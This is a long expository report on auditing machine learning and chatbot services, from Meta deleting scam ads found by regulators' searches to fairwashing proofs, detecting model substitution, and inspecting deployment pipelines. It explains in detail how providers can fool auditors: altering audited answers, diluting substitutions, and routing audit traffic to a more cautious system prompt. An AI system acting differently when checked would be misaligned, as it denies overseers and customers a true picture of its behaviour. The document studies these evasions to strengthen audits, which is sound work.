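Meta did something close to this in Japan in 2024, according to internal documents that Reuters described in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. The regulators monitored scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users used most often to search for fraudulent ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly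 and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification.

Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that each new search triggered a fresh check of the ads returned.

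Meta denies misleading anyone. It deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so the regulators did not see false results. Its spokesman argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, but that inference fails once the company has used the regulators' own keywords to find ads to delete. If a platform carries 100,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches can find 2,000 of them, deleting those 2,000 reduces the search results to zero and leaves 98% of the ads running. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Its investigation had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements", according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect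 Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

An official interface can also mislead by accident. In *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, Darius (2024) describes collecting the social media posts of about 400 political parties before the 2024 European elections, when he and his collaborators found serious faults in the data from TikTok's research interface. TikTok repaired the interface in July, after the vote. Nobody showed that the faults were deliberate. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. In both cases, researchers who relied only on the official channel would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

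### What a single interface can prove

Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair to whoever is checking it. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a company that uses one model for its customers and can put another behind its audit interface. They show that an auditor who has only the audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold.

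Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 loan applications, and the rule is that the approval rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men. The lender sees all the applications and knows the rule before it answers. It returns its real decisions if they comply, and otherwise looks for a set of answers that would comply and returns those. This fails only if no set of answers could comply, but then every lender would fail, however fair, and the test would be worthless. Otherwise the auditor receives compliant answers and can't tell from them whether they are the lender's real decisions.

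Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the auditor would only measure the audit interface more precisely. The lender can also change a large share of its answers and still pass an auditor who has no other information. If it really approves 50 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women, it has to report approvals for 40 women to pass, which means changing 28 of its 88 rejections, or about 32%.

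The result assumes that the lender knows which applications are the auditor's and what she will calculate from them, and that it can return any answers it likes. It also assumes that the auditor has no access to the weights, no other way to learn the lender's decisions, and no idea what the answers should be. The proof relies mostly on this last assumption. An auditor who knew anything about lending would be suspicious if the lender approved a woman with no income and rejected one with a high salary. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues reply that a company can make altered answers consistent with one another, but they take this from earlier research and do not prove it.

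Seeing every question in advance also helps the lender. An auditor could prevent this by sending the questions one at a time, which would hamper a lender that edits individual answers but not one that runs a fairer model on the audit interface.

### How few answers have to change

A lender close to the threshold needs to change very little. Godinot and colleagues consider a rule that limits the gap between two groups' approval rates, and prove that the number of changed answers must be at least:

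m = (true gap − permitted gap) × n<sub>min</sub>

Here n<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the audit, and m is rounded up. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by that group's size. In a balanced audit of 400 applications, each group has 200 people, so each change narrows the gap by 0.005. Hiding a gap that exceeds the permitted level by 0.01 therefore takes two changed answers.

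A gap of one percentage point is much smaller than the sampling error in such an audit, which is roughly nine points either way. So the example shows how easily a company can cross a pass mark, but gives little indication of how much unfairness it can hide. But a company can hide an excess of 10 points by changing only 20 answers, or 5% of the total. If just 40 of the 400 applicants are women, it only has to change four answers.

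The auditor can try to catch the changes with check questions, to which she already knows the provider's real answer. For example, she might have submitted the same application earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k check questions has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance that she catches at least one change is:

1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>

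With two changes in 400 answers, five check questions and q = 0.8, this is about 2%. She could raise it to about 18% with 50 check questions, but she would have to find the real answer to each one some other way.

Choosing the other questions more cleverly may not help either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a provider that answers honestly during the audit and then switches to a different model, which must give the same answers to the audited questions in case the auditor asks them again. They prove that if the provider's models can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions limits the provider more than random sampling with the right proportion of each group.

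If a lender can change its model's answers for applicants the auditor hasn't checked, the auditor can't infer those answers from the ones it has checked. Suppose the lender has 10,000 possible applicants, half of them women, and the auditor checks 500 men and 500 women and finds no gap in approval rates. The lender could later approve every unchecked man and reject every unchecked woman, which would produce a gap of 90 percentage points without altering a single audited answer. No strategy for choosing which applicants to check beats random sampling here, but random sampling can't rule out such a gap either.

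No lender would go that far, but the experiments suggest the problem is real for flexible models. When Godinot and colleagues audited 10% of each of three datasets, some models built from decision trees came close to the theoretical maximum of manipulability on two of them. Simple linear models were much less manipulable on the two larger datasets, because their answers about some people constrain their answers about others.

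### A second, independent source

The most direct remedy is to compare the audit interface's answers with data the provider doesn't control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest using what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. The lender's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public application form collects only a name. The auditor can guess gender from first names and predict what the audit interface should have returned. Some of her guesses will be wrong, so she needs to know how many mismatches an honest lender would produce.

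In the experiment, a model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, and its rate of positive answers for women was 24% of its rate for men. The simulated company changed 32% of the negative answers for women to positive, which was enough to pass the 80% rule. The auditor could make 750 queries and used 127 of them for cross-checks. Guessing gender from the last letters of French first names was 94.2% accurate, so an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 cross-checks, and more than 12 in fewer than 5% of audits. When more than 12 mismatches triggered an alarm, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

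Their formula predicts almost certain detection at these values. The reported figure is lower, probably because the formula treats the 32% as a share of all cross-checked answers, whereas the company altered only negative answers about women. Detection reached 100% with around 340 cross-checks, but the more of her budget the auditor uses on cross-checks, the less precisely she can measure fairness.

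A careful company could also escape detection more often than the one in the main experiment. Detection was 80% when the company changed answers at random, but fell to 37% when it changed the answers for women whom the model had only just rejected, which took fewer changes. A company that wants to deceive an auditor would presumably choose the second method, so 37% is the more useful figure for planning an audit.

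The auditor must also estimate the expected number of mismatches without the company's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that supplies this figure can always use it to hide manipulation. If the lender convinced her that guesses from names were right only 66% of the time, she would expect about 43 mismatches in 127, so 40 would not seem suspicious.

They label a company "manipulative" if it produces too many mismatches, and keep this verdict separate from the one on fairness. The separation is sensible, but the label goes too far. It would apply to a company with the same fault as TikTok's, but it might also apply to one whose API and website differ for the ordinary reasons Wang and colleagues ran into. The test shows only that the two sources differ, so someone still has to find out why.

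In Japan, Meta deleted the ads from both the library and the platforms, so a regulator who looked up the same celebrity in both places would have found no discrepancy. To expose what Meta did, regulators needed searches that Meta could not predict.

### What the auditor already knows

An auditor may also know roughly what the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who has a private set of examples with known correct answers, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. She sets a limit based on how many errors she would expect a competent model to make on them. A lender that changes its answers to look fair will usually make more errors, and if it exceeds the limit, she concludes that it manipulated the audit.

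The examples have to stay private, because a lender that knows both the examples and the limit can choose answers that are fair enough and accurate enough to pass. A public dataset therefore gives an auditor no protection. The proof is the same as the single-interface proof, with one more condition to satisfy.

Even private examples expose manipulation only in some cases. If the correct answers are equally favourable to both groups, the auditor cannot detect the manipulation, because the company can make its answers fairer without making them less accurate. The best way to manipulate an audit is a standard technique for making models fairer, which the company applies to its answers to the auditor but not to its decisions about customers.

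Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, comparing men and women, and on US census data, comparing racial groups. Companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 in four cases. The gap that a company could hide fell to zero in only one of them, which involved classifying whether a person was smiling. Good models rarely differ on smiles, so the auditor could set a strict limit. Predicting whether someone has a job is harder, and honest companies' models make enough errors that a dishonest company can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is probably more like predicting employment.

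### Hiding which questions count

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues takes away the company's knowledge of which questions matter. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without letting the owner learn which entry it was. The audit would go like this:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a list of, say, 2,000 applications.
2. The lender answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which stops it from changing the answers later.
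3. The auditor picks 400 at random and retrieves those answers. The lender doesn't learn which 400 she chose, and she doesn't see the other 1,600.
4. She calculates the gap in approval rates from the 400.

After set-up, retrieving an entry from a 128-kilobyte database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took around a millisecond.

The lender can no longer fix just the answers that count, so it has to make changes across the whole list. It also has to allow for bad luck, since the 400 might happen to show a wider gap than the full 2,000. According to the paper's main theorem, the lender will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes this many answers:

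m = (true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n<sub>min</sub>)) × N<sub>min</sub>

N<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group on the full list. For a balanced list, an excess gap of 0.01 and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 220 changes, compared with two in the ordinary audit. Five check questions would then catch the lender about 37% of the time.

The theorem shows that 220 changes are enough, not that the lender needs that many, although the paper sometimes describes the result as if it showed both. The usual approximation for sampling error suggests that about 80 changes would give the same 95% chance of passing, and five check questions would catch those about 15% of the time. That is still a clear improvement on 2%, but a much smaller one than the formula implies.

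Godinot and colleagues also calculated the effect for models trained on three real datasets: credit card defaults, reoffending (the COMPAS data) and hate speech on Twitter. In each case, the company wanted to hide half of its model's gap, and the auditor retrieved half of the listed answers.

| Data and groups compared | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden questions | Caught with 5 checks, ordinary | Caught with 5 checks, hidden | Caught with 50 checks, ordinary | Caught with 50 checks, hidden |
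|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 | 107 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 14 | 56 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 34 | 134 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 18% | 33% |
| Reoffending, gender | 20 | 79 | 5.6% | 10.9% | 44% | 68% |
| Reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 10.7% | 20.5% | 68% | 90% |
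| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2% | 3% |

In most rows, hiding the questions roughly doubles the chance of catching the company, but this is because the company is assumed to change double the share of its answers. When the formula's allowance for bad luck is larger than the permitted gap, no number of changes satisfies the formula, so Godinot and colleagues report the number that would remove the gap completely. By their figures, this happens in all seven rows. The columns for hidden questions therefore assume that the company removes its whole gap, while the columns for the ordinary audit assume that it removes half.

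A company willing to risk failing the audit could remove half the gap across the full list. It would then change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and run the same risk from the check questions, but it would pass only about half the time. Hiding the questions therefore reliably prevents the company from guaranteeing a pass with so few changes and so little risk.

The method also relies on the check questions to catch cheating, so the auditor still needs some real answers from outside the audit interface. The list also has to resemble the company's actual customers, because a lender could treat all 2,000 people on it fairly and still be unfair to everyone else.

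### From yes-or-no decisions to chatbots

The proofs and experiments in all four papers concern models that answer yes or no. Godinot and colleagues expect hidden questions to work for models that choose among several categories or predict a number, but none of the papers covers free text.

The single-interface result carries over easily to chatbots, which may be even simpler to disguise. The lender's answers had to satisfy a rule together, whereas auditors usually judge a chatbot's answers one at a time, and almost every question has some acceptable answer. If the bank's chatbot gives harmful advice on 2% of questions, and the bank knows which 3,000 questions come from the auditor, the bank only has to find and rewrite about 60 answers. The auditor would then calculate correctly from the answers she received and report a failure rate below 0.1%.

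Check questions and second sources are harder to use with a chatbot, because it may word its answer differently each time even when the auditor and customers get the same system. A single mismatch therefore means little, and the auditor has to compare failure rates. If the audit interface gives no harmful answers and the app gives them to 2% of customers, 127 questions sent through ordinary accounts have a 92% chance of turning up at least one. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 22%. An auditor with enough ordinary accounts to detect such a difference could audit the app through them instead of using the audit interface.

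Prior knowledge helps the auditor least. An auditor can use it to catch a lender that changes its answers to look fair, because such changes tend to make the answers less accurate. But a bank that rewrites its chatbot's answers for an auditor makes them better, so an auditor looking for suspiciously poor answers would find none.

Hiding the questions that count in a longer list is meant to make the company change more answers, but a bank could change them all at once by adding a cautious system prompt to the audit interface or using a better model there. A list of 200,000 questions would then be little better than one of 2,000, and hiding which ones count would hardly help. The auditor could expose the switch only by comparing the audit answers with those that customers receive.

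The theorem about random sampling assumes a model that can fit any pattern of answers to a finite set of inputs. No one has proved an equivalent for language models, but a chatbot's provider can get much the same effect by storing the audited questions with their answers and changing the model for everything else. An auditor who returned six months later with the same 3,000 questions would get the same answers, so she would need new ones to detect the change.

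## Checking which model is being served

In March, the developer's auditor approved version 4 of the model behind the bank's chatbot. In November, the bank wants to rely on her report, so it needs to know whether version 4 is still answering its customers. Model substitution means answering with a different model from the one named or audited. It can save a provider money, and a customer would rarely notice it from a single answer.

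### What counts as the same model

The strictest definition of "the same model" requires the weights to be identical, bit for bit. A hash can check this, but the definition is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-70B with a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight. The original scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and the copy scored 77.8%. Compression had changed nearly every number in the file, but most customers would call the copy the same model.

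Conversely, a new system prompt leaves every weight unchanged but can greatly change behaviour, as it did for GPT-5.2.

A service that uses a router may have no single model to identify. Suppose version 4, the audited model, gives harmful advice on 0.05% of questions and a cheaper model does so on 2%. If the router sends a tenth of questions to the cheaper model, the service's failure rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.25%. That is well over the 0.1% the rule allows, even though the audited model still answers nine questions in ten.

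In the last case, the provider updates the model but keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't publicly link it to a named version and date. The old audit provides little evidence about the updated model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, shows in theory and by experiment that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish that it will stay safe and honest after an update.

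For a certificate, the most useful definition counts the served system as the same if nothing has changed that could push the certified property outside its permitted range. Compression might keep a model's mortgage arithmetic within range but not its refusal of dangerous requests. The provider often has to repeat the audit to find out whether a change matters, so Abraham and Bucknall propose graded duties. A provider would disclose any change to a component such as the system prompt or router, update its documentation when answers to a fixed set of prompts drift, and repeat the full evaluation when abilities or refusals shift substantially. They offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

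### Names and version numbers

Customers usually rely on the name the API returns to tell which model they are using. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. Others are snapshot identifiers, which are supposed to denote one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they examined offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a list of the snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven developers with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot it used.

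Published evaluations are hard to match to the model names that APIs return. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't explain how these correspond to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the model its API offers. Anthropic came closest to a clear match because it named the snapshot it had evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even if the names matched exactly, customers would still have to trust the provider, because the provider writes the name that the API returns.

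Another ICML 2026 study, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached a similar result. None of the 13 providers it covered, seven developers and six hosts, publicly documented a full chain of custody, meaning a record that links a published safety evaluation to the system now answering customers. Their documents did not consistently identify the evaluated version, show customers which version was answering, or explain when a change would lead to a new evaluation or limit the claims based on the old one.

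The study also ran four small probes of deployed systems:

- one examined answers that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing;
- one compared different endpoints serving DeepSeek V3;
- one compared languages within a single deployment;
- one repeated deterministic tests, which minimise random variation, over 30 days.

Behaviour varied in all four respects. The comparisons between endpoints and over time are the most relevant to which model is being served. The other two show how an audit could mislead even if the model never changed, for example by counting only refusals or testing only in English. The study could not attribute the variation to any particular cause because the providers did not tie their services to an evaluated version.

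A version number can also stay the same while behaviour changes. *The name is not the model* reports a June 2026 test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the same 100 harmful requests at the same time through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Both routes used the same system prompt, which told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. A later test compared two routes within OpenRouter that reported an identical dated version. The model accepted about 27% of the requests on one and a few percent on the other.

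Under the same dated version, five runs through OpenRouter over twelve days gave acceptance rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. Sampling error on 100 requests is about ten points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. OpenRouter may have sent more of the later requests by the stricter route. The author suspects that hidden instructions or policies differed between the routes, in which case a hash of the weights would have matched on both. The test covered one model through one intermediary, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how common they are.

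### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The mismatch can also be on the tester's side. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two unnamed models' answers and vote for the better one. That score ranked second on the site's leaderboard. But the announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

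LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

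The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score. Meta had also disclosed that the ranked version was "experimental". But anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the second-place ranking was relying on another model's result. Meta had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 that Meta had tested privately on the site in the month before the release. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

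### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An auditor who can't rely on a model's name can test its identity from its answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family correctly but could not reliably give their size or say whether they had been compressed, and that a line in the system prompt could make other models identify themselves as Llama. Checking whether the answers are identical to those from a known copy of the model doesn't work either. Even when they always selected the most likely token, none of the answers to 100 queries matched exactly between commercial hosts and their own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

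A better method compares the whole pattern of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a reference copy that she runs herself. She counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, then calculates:

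distance = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the endpoint set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If two answers from the same set share 12 tokens on average, and so do two answers from different sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sets share only 9 tokens on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Some distance will appear by chance, so the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers into two random piles and recalculates the distance. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled distances, she concludes that the sources differ. An endpoint serving the claimed model then has a 5% chance of failing the test.

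In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models matched the weights that Meta had published. Each endpoint cost less than a dollar to test. To allow for legitimate variation, they passed any endpoint that matched the reference at either of two common levels of precision, and 11 still differed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test could not establish whether the hosts had compressed the models, changed how they selected tokens or done something else.

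Cai and colleagues later got weaker results. For smaller models, the same kind of test detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time. They also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' answers from the originals', but these did no better than chance. In earlier work, such classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart.

### Replacing a small share of the answers

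A provider that wants to avoid detection can substitute only some of its answers. If a share ρ of them comes from another model, the endpoint's average answer moves only ρ times as far from the reference. The distance in Gao and colleagues' test is a squared quantity, so:

distance with partial substitution = ρ² × distance with full substitution

Replacing only a tenth of the answers reduces the distance in the example from 6 to 0.06. Random variation doesn't shrink with the distance, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the difference. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a large Llama model's answers with answers from a compressed copy, the test flagged the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

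*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this practice dilution. It points out that auditors usually fix the number of queries in advance without knowing whether that number is enough to detect a given level of dilution. A system might therefore pass only because the test was too small.

### Honest differences between hosts

Honest hosts can run the same model with different settings. They choose how much randomness to use in selecting tokens, whether to penalise repetition, and whether to add a default system prompt, often without documenting these choices. If the auditor's reference copy uses one set of choices, she may accuse an honest host of substituting another model when only the settings differ. If she allows for a wide range of settings, her test becomes less likely to detect a real substitution.

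Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *API-TAIL*. They adapted Gao and colleagues' test to accept a range of honest settings, and with 200 requests it never detected a host that replaced 10% of its short answers. Their own method looks for individual answers that the named model would have been unlikely to write:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
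2. She runs the named model on her own computer to find the probability it would have given to each token in each answer.
3. She scores how surprising each answer is, adjusting one setting, the temperature, until the scores average about zero. This largely cancels out choices by the host that affect all its answers.
4. She counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than a set threshold, she flags the endpoint.

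The score for an answer is:

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the surprise at token t, or minus the logarithm of the token's probability. H<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise under the model's probability distribution at that point, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the surprise. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with her own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the strictest threshold that flags each configuration at most 5% of the time.

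The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest commercial endpoints for two open models. The researchers simulated dishonest hosts by mixing in real answers from other models. The table shows how often they detected substitution with 200 requests, ordinary settings and answers of up to 400 tokens when the host claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model that gave the replaced answers | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
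|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on another company's servers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The threshold in this case was five surprising answers. When a host replaces 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the substitute, and only six of them need to stand out. When it replaces 5%, six of about 10 must. The last two rows involve the same previous release, so how a company runs the substitute evidently affects detection too. Quietly keeping an old version in service, the most tempting substitution for a developer, was the hardest to catch.

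The results also depend on what the auditor lists as a legitimate version of the model. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar settings off their list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, whereas endpoints with heavily compressed weights usually passed on short answers.

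### Finding a reference to trust

API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in API charges per audit, but the auditor needs the named model's weights. She can download them from the developer if the model is open. She usually can't get them for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, but she can use the developer's official API as the reference instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The answers one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones. Comparing against the official API can expose a reseller, but it can't show whether the developer itself has changed models, because the reference would have changed too.

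An auditor can instead compare an endpoint's current outputs with its past ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Comparing these over time can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) analyses only the first token of each answer, so that frequent checks use few tokens.

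If the bank's auditor had recorded such a baseline in March, the bank could repeat the check every day and ask for a new audit if it detected a change. The check wouldn't show what had changed or whether it mattered, and new hardware might trigger it. It would also miss a substitution that had begun before March.

The auditor may also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. They recommend legal protection for tests done in good faith for auditing or research.

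### A mark in the reasoning summary

A cooperative provider can make identity easier to check. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some services display beside a model's answers. Before deployment, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of all tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. Later, she needs only a published summary and the model's claimed name. She counts how many of the summary's tokens are on the named model's list and flags a possible substitution if there are too few.

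When set to flag 1% of genuine summaries, the test caught on average 99.9% of substituted summaries about mathematics, 97.5% of those about general problems and 100% of those about programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. Half the summaries in these experiments came from the wrong model. But the test classifies each summary separately, so a low rate of substitution should be easier to detect than by comparing averages. If a provider replaced 5% of 200 summaries, the auditor could expect the test to flag about ten substituted summaries and two genuine ones.

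The four models in the main experiments were small, with at most seven billion parameters. The test did not reliably detect 8-bit compression of the smallest model, with detection rates between 4% and 45% depending on the subject. Rewriting the summaries lowered the average detection rate to 79% on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitute models to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the imitations passed. Even a genuine mark identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

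### What a match proves

The statistical tests of identity start by presuming that the provider is honest, so with only five prompts almost any provider would pass. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass should not count as certifying that a service is faithful. An auditor who wants to report a match should therefore state what her test could have detected:

> On 2 March, the auditor sent 200 ordinary requests to this endpoint. The answers were consistent with the published weights of Qwen3.8-27B under at least one of the listed settings. In trials, the same test detected 99% of hosts that routed a tenth of their requests to a smaller model from the same family. It detected none of the hosts that routed a tenth to the previous release as run on the developer's platform.

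Even with this statement, the bank couldn't carry over a precise failure rate. Suppose an update raised the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.5% and changed nothing else. In 200 answers, the auditor would expect one harmful answer instead of 0.2, a difference that no comparison of writing patterns could distinguish from chance. Real updates usually change other behavior too. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. A sensitive test may therefore detect an update through its side effects without showing whether the model has become more harmful.

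A match also doesn't show that the model is safe. If the reference copy gives harmful mortgage advice on 2% of questions, an endpoint that serves it faithfully will do the same and pass every identity test. A host that adds a cautious system prompt may fail the test while giving customers better advice.

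## Inspecting the pipeline

A provider that keeps its previous release in service without disclosing it can pass a test of its outputs alone. The provider's own records, if accurate, would show which release is running. A pipeline inspector uses those records, along with the code, the live system and information from the people who run it.

| Evidence | What an inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
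| Architecture documents | Which components the system should have, and in what order |
| Source code | What each component is able to do |
| Configuration history | Which prompts, settings and model versions were live on a given date |
| Deployment logs | When each release went live, and which path a single request took |
| Samples of real traffic | What customers ask and what they receive |
| Staff interviews | Why the system works as it does, and what the documents leave out |
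| Unannounced visits | Whether the records match the system on an ordinary day |

An inspector who reads only the code can be misled, because a component may be present but switched off. Bosch's engine software could recognise an emissions test, for instance, but Volkswagen had to set the constants that made it do so. The inspector therefore also needs the configuration, and the logs to confirm what happened.

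### From a certificate to one customer's request

Suppose an auditor asked the bank's chatbot 3,000 questions through an audit interface in March and found no harmful answers. In November, a regulator sends an inspector to find out whether the resulting certificate applies to the answers customers get.

1. She starts with the claim. The certificate tells customers something only if their questions take the same path as the auditor's did, so she has to compare the two paths.

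2. An engineer draws the path from the phone to the model and back. The drawing includes a component that fits answers to the screen, and it comes after the point at which the auditor read them. This exposes a later component that can change the output.

3. She asks the engineer to open the settings on the live servers while she watches. One rule adds a more cautious system prompt to anything that arrives through the audit interface, so the system treats auditors differently from customers. A manager explains that the team wrote the rule for a demonstration and forgot about it, but the certificate is misleading all the same.

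4. The configuration history lists four new system prompts since March. The system has changed since the audit.

5. Finally, she picks one customer's request from the logs and sets it beside one of the auditor's.

| Field in the log | Auditor, 4 March | Customer, 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Audit interface | Phone app |
| System prompt | Revision 12, with extra caution | Revision 16 |
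| Model that answered | Version 4 | A cheaper model |
| Length of the model's answer | 212 words | 208 words |
| Length of the displayed answer | 212 words | 150 words |

The customer's entry shows the remaining difference, which is that the answer came from another model. It also confirms that the app cut this answer, which the drawing had shown only to be possible.

One log entry shows the path of only one request. To estimate how often requests take each path, the inspector can draw 300 entries at random. If all 300 took the approved path, she can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than 1% of requests took another. If the router sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, about 30 of the 300 entries will list that model. Reading the model's name in a log is far easier than inferring it from writing style, but it works only if the name is correct. The bank's log contains whatever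 name the developer's API returned, so the inspector would also have to visit the developer to verify it.

### A model chosen for its answers

Even if every customer gets the audited model, the company may have chosen that model for a bad reason. A lender can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual applicants. If a rejected applicant sues, the lender can look for an accurate model that also rejects her and present it in court. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways of doing this.

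In "soft" manipulation, the company trains many plausible models and keeps one that gives the answer the company wants. In "hard" manipulation, it edits the numbers inside a trained model to change one person's result. For example, a model built from decision trees adds up the values of the branches a person lands in. If the model has enough branches, the company can raise some values and lower others so that the changes cancel out for everyone except the target.

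Chou and colleagues tried both methods on four standard datasets covering credit, income and reoffending. By editing a model, they could reverse the decision for anyone in the validation data, with one exception, while keeping the model's error score within 1% of the original's. By searching through about 2,400 to 2,800 trained models per dataset, they could reverse only 5% to 49% of decisions at the same tolerance, depending on the dataset. When they also required the models to do well on other measures, including the selection ratio in New York City's hiring rules, the range fell to 3% to 35%.

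They then set out what an auditor would catch at each level of disclosure:

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus black-box testing | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
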